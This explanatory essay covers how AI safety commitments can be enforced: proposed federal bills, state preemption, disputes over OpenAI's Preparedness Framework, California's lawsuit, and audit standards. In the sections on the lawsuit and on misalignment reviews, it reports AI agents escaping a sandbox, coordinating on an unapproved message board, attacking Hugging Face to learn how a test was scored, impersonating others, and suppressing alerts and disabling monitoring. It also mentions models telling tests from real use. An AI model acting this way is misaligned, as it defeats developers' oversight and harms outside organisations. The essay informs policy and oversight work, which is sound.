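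Large developers would also need an annual audit of whether they had "substantially complied" with their frameworks. The auditor could charge a fee that did not depend on the result, but could have no financial interest in the company. Penalties could reach $1 million for each day a violation continued. If Alder left its model on sale for 30 days with an inadequate filter, it could owe up to $30 million.

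The largest developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether their frameworks and safeguards were adequate. This requirement would apply to developers that, over the previous three years, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on developing AI. Birch's wording would protect it much less here, because the verifier would judge whether a filter that stops 96% of requests is good enough, whatever Birch had promised.

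The verifier would apply a loose standard of its own. Under the bill, safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. If a verifier puts the chance of a $50 billion disaster at one in 1,000, the expected loss is $50 million, and a commercially successful model would easily pass. Another verifier might put the chance at one in ten, for an expected loss of $5 billion. Nobody can yet estimate such probabilities well enough to settle the disagreement, as Caputo and colleagues found for several risks.

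The bill would move discretion from developers to licensed verifiers. Each verifier would propose its own benchmarks and methods, which the Commerce Department would have to approve before granting a licence. Developers would choose which verifier to hire, so they might look for lenient ones. The department could revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out not to be acceptably safe, unless the verifier had spotted the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

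As introduced, the bill requires a developer to respond to a verifier's recommendations within 14 days, but not to adopt them. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model only if it presented an "imminent" catastrophic risk. On 19 November Trahan outlined revisions that would let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026).

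### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic has circulated its own bill in Congress, and Politico published the text on 16 October. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess developers and their models, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the outcome. An evaluator would have 72 hours to report finding an imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control would cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The department could then ask a federal judge to halt the model, but could not halt it on its own.

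Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. In comments that thezvi quotes in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he describes rulemaking as very strong in the FRONTIER Act and almost nonexistent in Anthropic's draft. Without rulemaking, officials could do little to force a company like Birch to define its terms. Bullock prefers Anthropic's provisions on auditors, who would work continuously and have better access to information.

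He also gives a safety-minded reason for limiting officials' powers: a president hostile to a particular AI company could abuse them. Anthropic has some cause for concern, since the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February and made it suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Thezvi still rejects the bargain, because the draft would override important state laws and offer little enforcement in return.

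### Would federal law override the states?

Both bills would displace state rules on disclosure of catastrophic risks, third-party audits and incident reporting. The July 2026 *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the state laws the FRONTIER Act targets. Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law", so the dispute is partly about whether its draft is strong enough to meet that condition.

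Trahan's November revisions would turn the FRONTIER Act's override of state laws into "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises the question of who would decide which laws are more protective. The comparison is easy for incident reports, because the bill's 72-hour deadline is stricter than California's 15-day one. It is harder for penalties, because Illinois allows up to $3 million per violation, while the federal bill allows $1 million per day.

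The FRONTIER Act bans misleading statements only in a developer's reports on its models, and only if the developer knowingly made them. California's SB 53 bans them wherever they appear and does not require the state to prove that the company knew they were false. Under the July text, federal law might override California's broader ban, although states could still enforce general laws against deception. If federal law set only a minimum standard, California's ban would probably survive.

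Trahan had not released the full revised text by late November. Democrats won majorities in both houses in that month's elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes an apparent voter mandate to act on AI but no settled plan. Rebecca Kern, a reporter who covers the issue, told Broadband Breakfast that Democrats could now hold out for stronger safeguards instead of accepting compromises from the outgoing Congress. The new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, and any bill not passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

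## What happened when outsiders alleged a broken commitment

Until SB 53 took effect in January 2026, an outsider who thought a developer had broken a safety promise could do little except accuse it publicly, as researchers, campaigners and politicians did several times. California has since taken OpenAI to court, though not under SB 53.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded leading AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, on matters such as testing by outside experts, labels for AI-generated content and the security of model weights. Seven companies signed in July, eight more in September, and Apple a year later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen against a detailed rubric based on the commitments, giving credit only for what each company had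 publicly disclosed.

OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 52%. Companies did worst on securing model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero on this measure, so the other five must have averaged about 54%.

The commitment on weights was to "invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards". A company could keep it by spending almost any amount, and didn't have to show what it had bought. A score of zero therefore means only that the company had published nothing the researchers could credit; it may still have protected its weights. The commitment fails two of the four tests, because the duty is indeterminate and outsiders can't get the evidence. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies disclose how they meet their public commitments, in a form that others can verify.

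A low score is also weak evidence of a breach. The researchers had to decide what counted as investing in security before scoring it, and a company could answer that it never promised those particular things. Major AI companies signed another White House agreement on responsible development after the incidents of summer 2026, but it is also nonbinding, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*.

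### Google's late report and xAI's missed deadline

Two disputes in 2025 concerned dates, which should be easy for outsiders to check. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March. It published a model card 22 days later with only a brief section on safety, and on 28 April it added details of its tests for dangerous capabilities. In August, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments, as TIME's *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge* (2025) reported.

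Google had agreed in Seoul to "provide public transparency" on how it assesses and manages risk, and to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments take part. It had also promised the White House in 2023 to publish reports on significant new models, but neither promise included a deadline.

Google first responded in April, saying that the March release was experimental and that it would publish a model card when the model was ready for general release. By then the company had opened the model to users of its free app. In August, Google told TIME that it was honouring its commitments and that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested the model, though it had given the institute access only after the release.

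Nobody disputed the dates, but people disagreed about whether an experimental model that millions of people could use had been "released", and whether 34 days was too long to wait for the details. Google's commitments didn't make clear what counted as a release or how soon the details were due, so the accusation remained a matter of opinion, and Google faced no penalty.

xAI had set itself a deadline. In February 2025 it published an eight-page draft framework and promised a revised version within three months. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' promises, pointed out in May that the deadline had passed, according to TechCrunch's *xAI's promised safety report is MIA* (2025). xAI had not publicly acknowledged missing it. The company published the finished framework on 20 August, about three months late.

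Anyone could confirm that breach by checking the date and looking online. The promise passed all four tests, but xAI faced no consequence for breaking it except some bad press.

Dates seem easier to check than judgements about risk, but only if the company has promised a date. A promise to publish a report with no deadline is nearly as hard to enforce as a promise to take appropriate care. Deadlines also have limited value for safety, because xAI could have met its deadline with a framework that committed it to very little.

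### OpenAI and GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said it was the first to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI was in effect treating the model as capable enough to help cause significant harm through cyberattacks.

Within days, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required at that level. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, describes these as measures to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its true capabilities. They are separate from safeguards against criminals who might use the model. SB 53 had been in force for less than six weeks, and the accusation was the first public test of its rule that large developers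 must follow their own frameworks.

Outsiders had three documents to work from: the framework, Altman's announcement and the safety report that OpenAI published with the model. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place before release. In the reply that Nolan reports, OpenAI argued that this model didn't need the safeguards, and did not claim to have put them in place.

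OpenAI called the wording of its framework "ambiguous" and pointed to the safety report, where it had explained that it meant to require the extra safeguards only for models with high cyber risk "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over extended periods. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability.

The two sides were therefore applying different rules:

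- The Midas Project's reading: if a model is High for cybersecurity, it needs the safeguards.
- OpenAI's reading: if a model is High for cybersecurity and also has long-range autonomy, it needs the safeguards.

### The clause, term by term

Sorting the terms as a legislative drafter would separates what anyone could look up from what OpenAI had to decide.

| Term | What it means | How an outsider could settle it | In dispute? |
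|---|---|---|---|
| "High" for cybersecurity | Capable enough to help cause significant cyber harm | Altman announced it | No |
| "In conjunction with" | Cyber risk alone is not enough | By interpreting the framework | Yes |
| "Long-range" | Over "extended periods", with no number of hours or days | No agreed test | Yes |
| "Autonomy" | Operating independently, with no stated limit on human help | No agreed test | Yes |
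| Safeguards | Measures against deception, sabotage and hidden abilities | From what OpenAI publishes, or by inspection | OpenAI said it did not need them |
| Before deployment | By the day of release | The release date is public | No |

The phrase "in conjunction with" matters most because it turns one condition into two. OpenAI had kept its commitment only if its reading of the phrase was correct and the model lacked long-range autonomy, so its critics needed to disprove only one of these claims.

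OpenAI's reading fits the purpose of the safeguards, because a model that can't work alone for long has few opportunities for sabotage, however good it is at hacking. Fuller approached the case of the truck in the park by asking what the rule was for, and the same approach would favour OpenAI here.

The case against OpenAI's reading is partly about timing. OpenAI explained the extra condition in a document released with the model, when the explanation was already useful to the company. The Midas Project argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Courts often interpret ambiguous contract wording against the party that drafted it, for much the same reason. A safety framework isn't a contract with the public, so a court would not have to apply that principle, but it seems sensible for a document that a company writes, interprets and applies alone.

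Some critics denied that the criteria were ambiguous. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that they did not look ambiguous to him from the relevant documents. He thought OpenAI was blaming the wording instead of admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release.

### Could anyone show that the model lacked autonomy?

Even under OpenAI's interpretation, someone has to establish whether the model could work independently for long periods. OpenAI said it had based its answer on "proxy evaluations", meaning tests of related abilities, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed that answer. It acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was still developing better tests.

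The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked the ability. An earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. This is good reason for suspicion but not proof, since a model can outperform every rival and still fall short of a threshold that no model has reached. More generally, Bengio and colleagues warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testing before release could miss dangerous abilities.

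Under the Midas Project's reading, outsiders can check whether the clause's trigger was met, because OpenAI's chief executive had announced that the model met it. Under OpenAI's reading, the trigger also depends on an ability that only OpenAI assesses, using evaluations it admits are imperfect. The outcome therefore depended on the first of the four tests, whether the trigger is determinate.

The two uncertainties call for different remedies. OpenAI could have clarified whether the safeguards depend on long-range autonomy with one sentence, such as "A model that is High for cybersecurity needs these safeguards whether or not it has long-range autonomy", or one saying the opposite. Defining long-range autonomy is harder. The company could set a line at, say, completing half of a fixed set of tasks that take a skilled programmer a full working day. Outsiders could check that, but the line might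 be in the wrong place. A developer that cites immature science as a reason for vague wording has a fair point about defining capabilities, but not about stating which conditions trigger the safeguards.

### What SB 53 could do about it

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires little more than that a company follow its own plan and be honest about it. OpenAI could have amended the framework before the release and published its justification within 30 days. Instead, it said it was clarifying what the framework had always meant. If a court agreed, OpenAI would have had no change to justify. If the court disagreed, the release would have violated the framework's original wording.

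The law protects reasonable statements made in good faith, so an honest misreading might excuse OpenAI for announcing that it had complied. That protection does not cover the separate duty to follow the framework. To prove a breach of that duty, the attorney general would have to persuade a court of one of the critics' two arguments, and the lack of a good test for autonomy would make the second much harder to prove.

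OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing state law but could not confirm or deny any investigation. No penalty or official interpretation of the clause has become public. The Midas Project had used public documents to find a plausible breach within days, but only the attorney general could bring a case.

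### The incident behind California's lawsuit

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an environment meant to be isolated and attacked Hugging Face over about two and a half days. OpenAI said it did not know it had lost control of them until Hugging Face told it about the attack.

METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents had been communicating through an unapproved message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. METR could examine the agents' behaviour and reasoning, a kind of evidence the Midas Project had no access to in February.

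California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August. His office subpoenaed OpenAI for evidence at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). On 16 November, Bonta sued the company OpenAI Group and its affiliated non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, in San Francisco Superior Court.

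### A case that does not rest on SB 53

The lawsuit brings one claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It brings a second for public nuisance, which IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes as harm to a community or a considerable number of people. The front page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites these two laws, not SB 53, as the basis for the case, and the opening paragraphs mention neither SB 53 nor the Preparedness Framework.

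They come close to a claim about the framework. The state alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. But the opening doesn't identify the policies. If they are unpublished, outsiders could never have checked whether OpenAI followed them, and the state would need OpenAI's records to prove the allegation.

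SB 53 does not fit the July incident well. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the law requires developers to report critical incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, but excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. It also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, unless this happens in a test designed to bring out that behaviour. OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking ability, so a lawyer might argue that this exclusion does not apply. Even if that argument succeeded, it would show only that OpenAI should have reported the incident to the state's emergency office, not that it had tested its models recklessly.

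The state could instead have accused OpenAI of breaking its framework, but it would have had to identify a commitment specific enough to be broken. The older laws apply regardless of what the framework contains.

| Route | What the state has to show | How much depends on the developer's wording |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, duty to follow the framework | The developer broke a commitment in its framework | Almost everything |
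| SB 53, misleading statements | A materially false or misleading statement, outside the good-faith exemption | Much |
| Unfair competition, fraudulent practices | Statements or conduct likely to deceive the public | Much |
| Unfair competition, unfair practices | Unfair business conduct, such as unsafe testing | Little |
| Public nuisance | An unreasonable interference with the public | Little |

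In its nuisance claim, California argues that the risk unsafe tests pose to companies, public bodies and people online outweighs the tests' value to society, IBTimes UK reports. This standard is vague, but a judge decides what counts as unreasonable, whereas OpenAI could decide for itself whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy.

*Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a LessWrong summary of the complaint, reports that California's fraud claim unusually counts the agents' own deceptions, including impersonation, among OpenAI's fraudulent acts. If a court accepted that theory, a developer could be liable for deceptive messages its models send to other people's computers, even if everything the developer told the public was true.

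### How safety assurances become deceptive statements

The rest of the fraud claim concerns what OpenAI told customers and the public. In its complaint, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that the company gave misleading assurances that it used appropriate safeguards throughout development, monitored its models robustly, had test environments secure enough to contain them, and ran experiments under strict control with constant oversight.

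Some of these would be much easier to disprove than others. "Appropriate" is as vague here as in a safety framework, and OpenAI could argue that such a general assurance is an opinion about its own work. "Constant oversight" is closer to a statement of fact, and dates are again the best evidence. If hundreds of agents attacked another company for more than two days and the developer learned about it from the victim, its oversight was not constant in any ordinary sense.

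Much of the case depends on OpenAI's exact words. The complaint's opening uses the phrases "strict control" and "constant oversight" without quotation marks, as the state's description. It would be harder to prove that a company had broken a commitment if it had written "we monitor our tests" rather than "we monitor every test at all times". Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, writes that organisations such as METR have told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test. OpenAI might argue that an automated monitor counts as oversight even if it missed the attack.

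The state also objects that OpenAI omits or removes safeguards during training and experiments. This criticism is weak on its own, because a developer has to switch off the filters that make a model refuse to learn whether it can hack. A company that left them on might underestimate the danger. The better question is whether the test environment was secure enough for a model without its filters. The state alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. NPR reports that OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

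Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state generally has to show that a statement was likely to deceive people, not that the company meant to. SB 53, which California wrote for frontier developers, is less strict because it has a good-faith exemption. The older consumer law may therefore be a stronger check on safety claims.

### Eighty losses of control

OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR reported that this was more than the company had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. Bonta called the attack on Hugging Face "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK cautions that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Because there is no common definition of losing control, the figure could include anything from a serious break-in to an agent posting a message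 where it shouldn't have, and another developer that counted differently might report ten cases or a thousand.

California accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts, some public information and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and would not give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI denies this. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had not identified another incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). The state points to an OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian government health statistics portal in June.

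Pusateri also complained to NPR that the state seemed to be picking on OpenAI for a problem that all the leading developers have found. Anthropic and Meta have reported that their systems broke into places they shouldn't have. This could help OpenAI against the claim that its testing was unreasonable, since a court might compare its precautions with those of its competitors. It does little to answer the claim about misleading statements, because whether OpenAI's assurances were true doesn't depend on its rivals' security failures.

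OpenAI says it has responded to the incident openly by publishing technical and independent reports, strengthening its safeguards and creating a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions or goals. Bonta is using some of the company's disclosures as evidence against it. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he cites OpenAI's report in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. He also cites its later finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Other developers' lawyers have probably noticed, and if the state punishes candour more reliably than silence, companies will publish less unless the law requires otherwise.

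### What the court could order

No court has ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law or created a public nuisance. California is seeking penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so the total would depend heavily on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 losses of control were a violation, the two OpenAI entities would owe $400,000 between them (80 × $2,500 × 2), less than the maximum for one violation of SB 53. If the court instead counted a violation for each of a million customers who received a misleading assurance, they would owe $5 billion.

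The state is also asking for court orders to change OpenAI's conduct and for any profits from the alleged misconduct. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that a judge could require better monitoring of agents and other safeguards. Such an order could be more precise than anything in OpenAI's framework. It might specify how quickly the company must detect an escaped agent and who must inspect the test environment, and OpenAI could not rewrite it without the court's permission.

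Ho sees another possible benefit in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant evidence. Discovery could produce a fuller account of what happened, including whether OpenAI followed the internal policies that the state accuses it of breaking. Fifteen other states have told the company to preserve its records on Hugging Face, and the Federal Trade Commission has opened an investigation of the whole industry. Myrow notes that a settlement before trial could keep much of the evidence from the public.

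## What auditors need from a policy and what they have found

An auditor can read a developer's records while the company is still deciding whether to release a model, whereas a court can usually compel the company to hand them over only after something has gone wrong. But reading the records doesn't settle what the company's promises meant, and accountants have rules against giving an opinion until someone has settled that.

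### What counts as a suitable criterion

Accountants give opinions on many things besides accounts, such as a company's carbon emissions or its data security. Many follow ISAE 3000, a general standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board. Before accepting the work, the practitioner (the standard's term for whoever gives the opinion) must establish that there are suitable criteria for measuring the subject. A practitioner can confirm that a factory emitted 900 tonnes of carbon dioxide under a published method of counting, but not that its emissions were "responsible". The standard expressly excludes vague descriptions of expectations as criteria.

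ISAE 3000 has five tests of suitability, and a clause in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy illustrates them. The clause requires Anthropic to commission a full external review of any Risk Report that covers a model past Anthropic's threshold for automated research and whose public version is "significantly redacted". A practitioner might be asked to determine whether Anthropic commissioned every review the clause required.

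| Test | What suitable criteria do | How "significantly redacted" fares |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Help readers make decisions | Passes: readers want an outside check on evidence they can't see |
| Completeness | Omit nothing that could reasonably change those decisions | Doubtful: evidence that Anthropic left out of the internal version too would not count as redacted |
| Reliability | Lead different practitioners to reasonably consistent results | Fails: one might count pages, while another asks whether the missing passages change the conclusion |
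| Neutrality | Produce results free from bias | Doubtful: Anthropic's own officers, board or trust decide, and a "no" spares the company a review |
| Understandability | Produce results that readers can follow | Doubtful: the words are plain, but readers can't tell how much redaction a "no" allows |

Most discretionary wording would fail on reliability. The practitioner could decline the work, ask Anthropic to define "significantly", or report on something narrower, such as how many passages Anthropic removed. An opinion meant for the public also needs criteria the public can read, so a definition in a private memo would not be enough.

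An audit can therefore push a developer to write checkable rules, because the company wants a favourable opinion and the practitioner can't give one until the company has defined its terms. But this works only if a law, customer or investor requires an opinion under such a standard. Organisations such as METR instead write expert reviews, in which they can dispute vague claims. Such reviews suit an immature science, but they also let the company leave its terms undefined.

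### Procedures, facts and acceptable risk

People use the word "audit" for at least three jobs:

- checking that a company followed its procedures, for example that the right official approved a release
- checking that a factual claim is true, for example that a filter stopped 96% of dangerous requests
- judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable

A signature and a date may be enough to check that a procedure was followed. Checking a fact about a model takes technical skill and access to the model or its test logs. Judging whether a risk is acceptable also requires deciding how much risk society should bear, which Caputo and colleagues consider a political question.

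METR did the last two of these jobs in a single review in May (METR, 2026). It examined the argument in Anthropic's February Risk Report that Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had based part of its case on a survey about how people inside the company used the model. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", a mistake that anyone with the raw responses could have confirmed.

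METR needed expertise to raise its other objections. It thought the survey had too few respondents and answer options that were too coarse, and its earlier research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI greatly accelerating research before fully automating it. Six months later, METR found evidence of such an acceleration at Anthropic.

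METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It based its agreement that the risk was very low on evidence that emerged after the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. That lack of reports is reasonable evidence about a model that many outsiders use, but it would be weak evidence about one that only Anthropic's staff can use. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response, and published a second version of its review to match the expected changes. Someone checking only procedures would have confirmed that Anthropic had published a Risk Report, but would not have found these problems with it.

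### Reviewing compliance with a framework

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how an outsider could check whether a developer follows its own safety framework. It distinguishes this compliance review from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and the company's implementation of it are good enough. The paper focuses on voluntary reviews, but Illinois will require a similar check every year from 2028.

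No single type of reviewer has all the skills needed. The Big Four accounting firms know how to run compliance reviews and protect clients' secrets but know little about frontier AI. Evaluation organisations such as METR and Apollo Research know frontier AI but are weaker in the other two areas, and as of 2025 they had never done a compliance review. Homewood and colleagues also considered law firms, consultancies, security auditors and specialist AI auditors, and found gaps in each. Their more ambitious proposals pair a Big Four firm with AI specialists.

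The reviewer could draw on four kinds of information. Suppose a company promises in its framework that a safety committee will approve every filter before release. Structural information, such as an organisation chart, shows that the committee exists. Procedural information, such as internal reports, shows how the company intends the approval to work. Operational information, including interviews with staff, might reveal that the committee hasn't met for months. Technical information, such as the company's code, shows whether the filter is switched on.

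There are also three methods of assessment. The reviewer can apply the framework's text as it stands, or translate it into a list of controls and check whether the company has put each one in place. The remaining method is to translate the text into processes and judge whether each has reached a target level of maturity. Homewood and colleagues combine these choices into three levels of ambition:

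| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four firm | Big Four firm and evaluation firm | Big Four firm and domain experts |
| Information | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | All four kinds |
| Method | The framework's text as it stands | Short list of controls | Full list of controls |
| Disclosure | Public learns that a review took place | Public learns the overall result; key parties get a summary | Public gets the summary; key parties get detailed results |
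| If the company falls short | No delay | Delay some actions until it complies in a few key areas | Delay some actions until it complies in key areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

Birch, the invented company that promises "appropriate safeguards", would easily pass a minimalist review, because the reviewer would ask only whether Birch considered its safeguards appropriate, and Birch would say yes. A review against a list of controls would be harder to pass, because the list would need entries such as "before each release, the filter stops at least 950 of 1,000 dangerous requests, and the head of safety signs the result". The reviewer could then check both the number and the signature.

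However, that entry could remain private. Under the more ambitious proposal, the public would learn that Birch had complied but not that compliance required 95%. An audit could therefore leave a company with a precise internal rule and the same vague public promise. Birch's engineers would at least have a number to meet, and an attorney general could subpoena the document that records it.

Homewood and colleagues warn that reviews could become "mere box-ticking exercises" if commitments are vague enough to permit almost any conduct. They suggest that reviewers list every commitment that was too unclear to assess, and that developers replace optional wording with conditions. For example, Anthropic said in its 2025 policy that it "may also solicit external expert input" before its final decisions on capabilities and safeguards. It could instead have specified the circumstances in which it would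 consult an expert.

Companies have reasons to hesitate before agreeing to a review. A reviewer might leak secrets, and employees may hide problems because they fear retaliation or a drop in the company's value. If a review records a danger and the company does nothing, the record could also help prove negligence, much as California is now using OpenAI's disclosures against it.

### Four levels of assurance

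*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader audit. The auditor would verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and compare the developer's practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audit would cover the whole company, including models that only its staff use, and risks ranging from misuse and theft to social harms such as addiction to AI.

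Because some audits dig deeper than others, the proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence to place in the findings:

- AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly reach conclusions about a particular system.
- AAL-2 gives auditors more non-public information. They rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the company.
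- AAL-3 goes further in the same direction. Auditors take fewer assumptions for granted and examine the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks.
- AAL-4 lets auditors rule out materially significant deception by the company.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 technically and organisationally out of reach for now. The levels describe how much confidence an audit provides, not how safe the company is, so an AAL-4 audit could conclude with great confidence that a company is dangerous.

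Suppose an auditor has to assess Birch's "appropriate safeguards", and Birch reports that its filter stopped 960 of 1,000 dangerous requests. An AAL-1 auditor could confirm that this figure matches Birch's test log. An AAL-2 auditor might rerun the test, read the minutes of the release decision and learn whether Birch's own staff thought 96% was enough. An AAL-3 auditor might rule out the possibility that Birch ran the test five times and reported only the best result. An AAL-4 auditor could also rule out a forged log or a secret second model.

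Even an AAL-4 auditor could not tell from Birch's records whether 96% is appropriate. Brundage and colleagues would partly solve this problem by letting auditors choose their own measures and criteria instead of only validating the company's. An auditor could then say that Birch had fallen behind if every other developer's filter stopped 99%. This would move discretion from Birch to the auditor, but it would not make Birch's public promise more precise.

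Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that assess AI companies, and would probably gain from a growing demand for audits. But the paper also proposes limits on auditors. Each finding would state the conditions under which it holds and lapse when those conditions change, so an opinion on Birch's filter would expire if Birch replaced the filter. Policymakers would also set up a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees American accounting firms, and it could revoke their accreditation.

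### When Anthropic's policy calls for a review

Anthropic's policy provides for two kinds of outside review. One is a check by a third party, about once a year, on whether the company has followed the policy's main procedures. This review takes place regardless of what Anthropic's models can do, and it does not assess whether the procedures kept anyone safe.

The external review covers the content of a Risk Report and is required under the clause about significant redactions. Beyond that, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, version 3.0 committed the company only to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive, public external review.

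Anthropic has gone further than that clause requires. In August it did not believe that any of its models had crossed the threshold for automated research, so the clause did not require it to have its August report reviewed, but METR reviewed two sections of the report. Such voluntary reviews give the public more information than the policy guarantees, but Anthropic could stop commissioning them without violating the policy.

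The February rewrite also left the annual reviewer with fewer firm promises to check. Thezvi describes the new version as a plan of action, "not a set of commitments". The reviewer can still confirm that Anthropic published its Risk Reports on schedule, recorded its changes to the policy and obtained the required approvals. But the reviewer could report only whether Anthropic had met the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, because missing one would not breach the policy.

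### METR's review of the misalignment claim

The most revealing of these reviews, published on 20 October 2026, concerned Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend, for instance by quietly sabotaging research it was supposed to help with.

Anthropic rated this risk "very low" in February. It raised the rating to "low" in August because its models had attacked other organisations' systems during tests, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic's 186-page report also revealed two unreleased models more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Staff were heavily using the stronger one, Model 2, to write software and generate training data, so a misaligned model could do damage even if the company never sold it.

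Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating with eight claims. They include the following:

- The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harmful things without anyone noticing.
- It is very unlikely that they have a severe and pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has failed to discover.
- If they are misaligned in ways that Anthropic knows about, or only in particular contexts, safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe.
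- If they have an undiscovered, pervasive misalignment, safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent one.

A reader can reject one of these claims without rejecting the overall rating. If the models are too weak to cause a catastrophe in secret, the risk could be low even if Anthropic is wrong about their aims and its monitoring is poor.

METR's reviewers came close to this position. Their best guess in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if one arose.

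These judgements are compatible, just as a doctor can think that a patient is probably healthy and also that the tests would have missed the disease. But the basis for METR's agreement is unlikely to last, because developers are working to make each new model more capable. In its list of limitations, Anthropic acknowledges that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow. If that happened, Anthropic would have to rely on the parts of its case that METR found least convincing.

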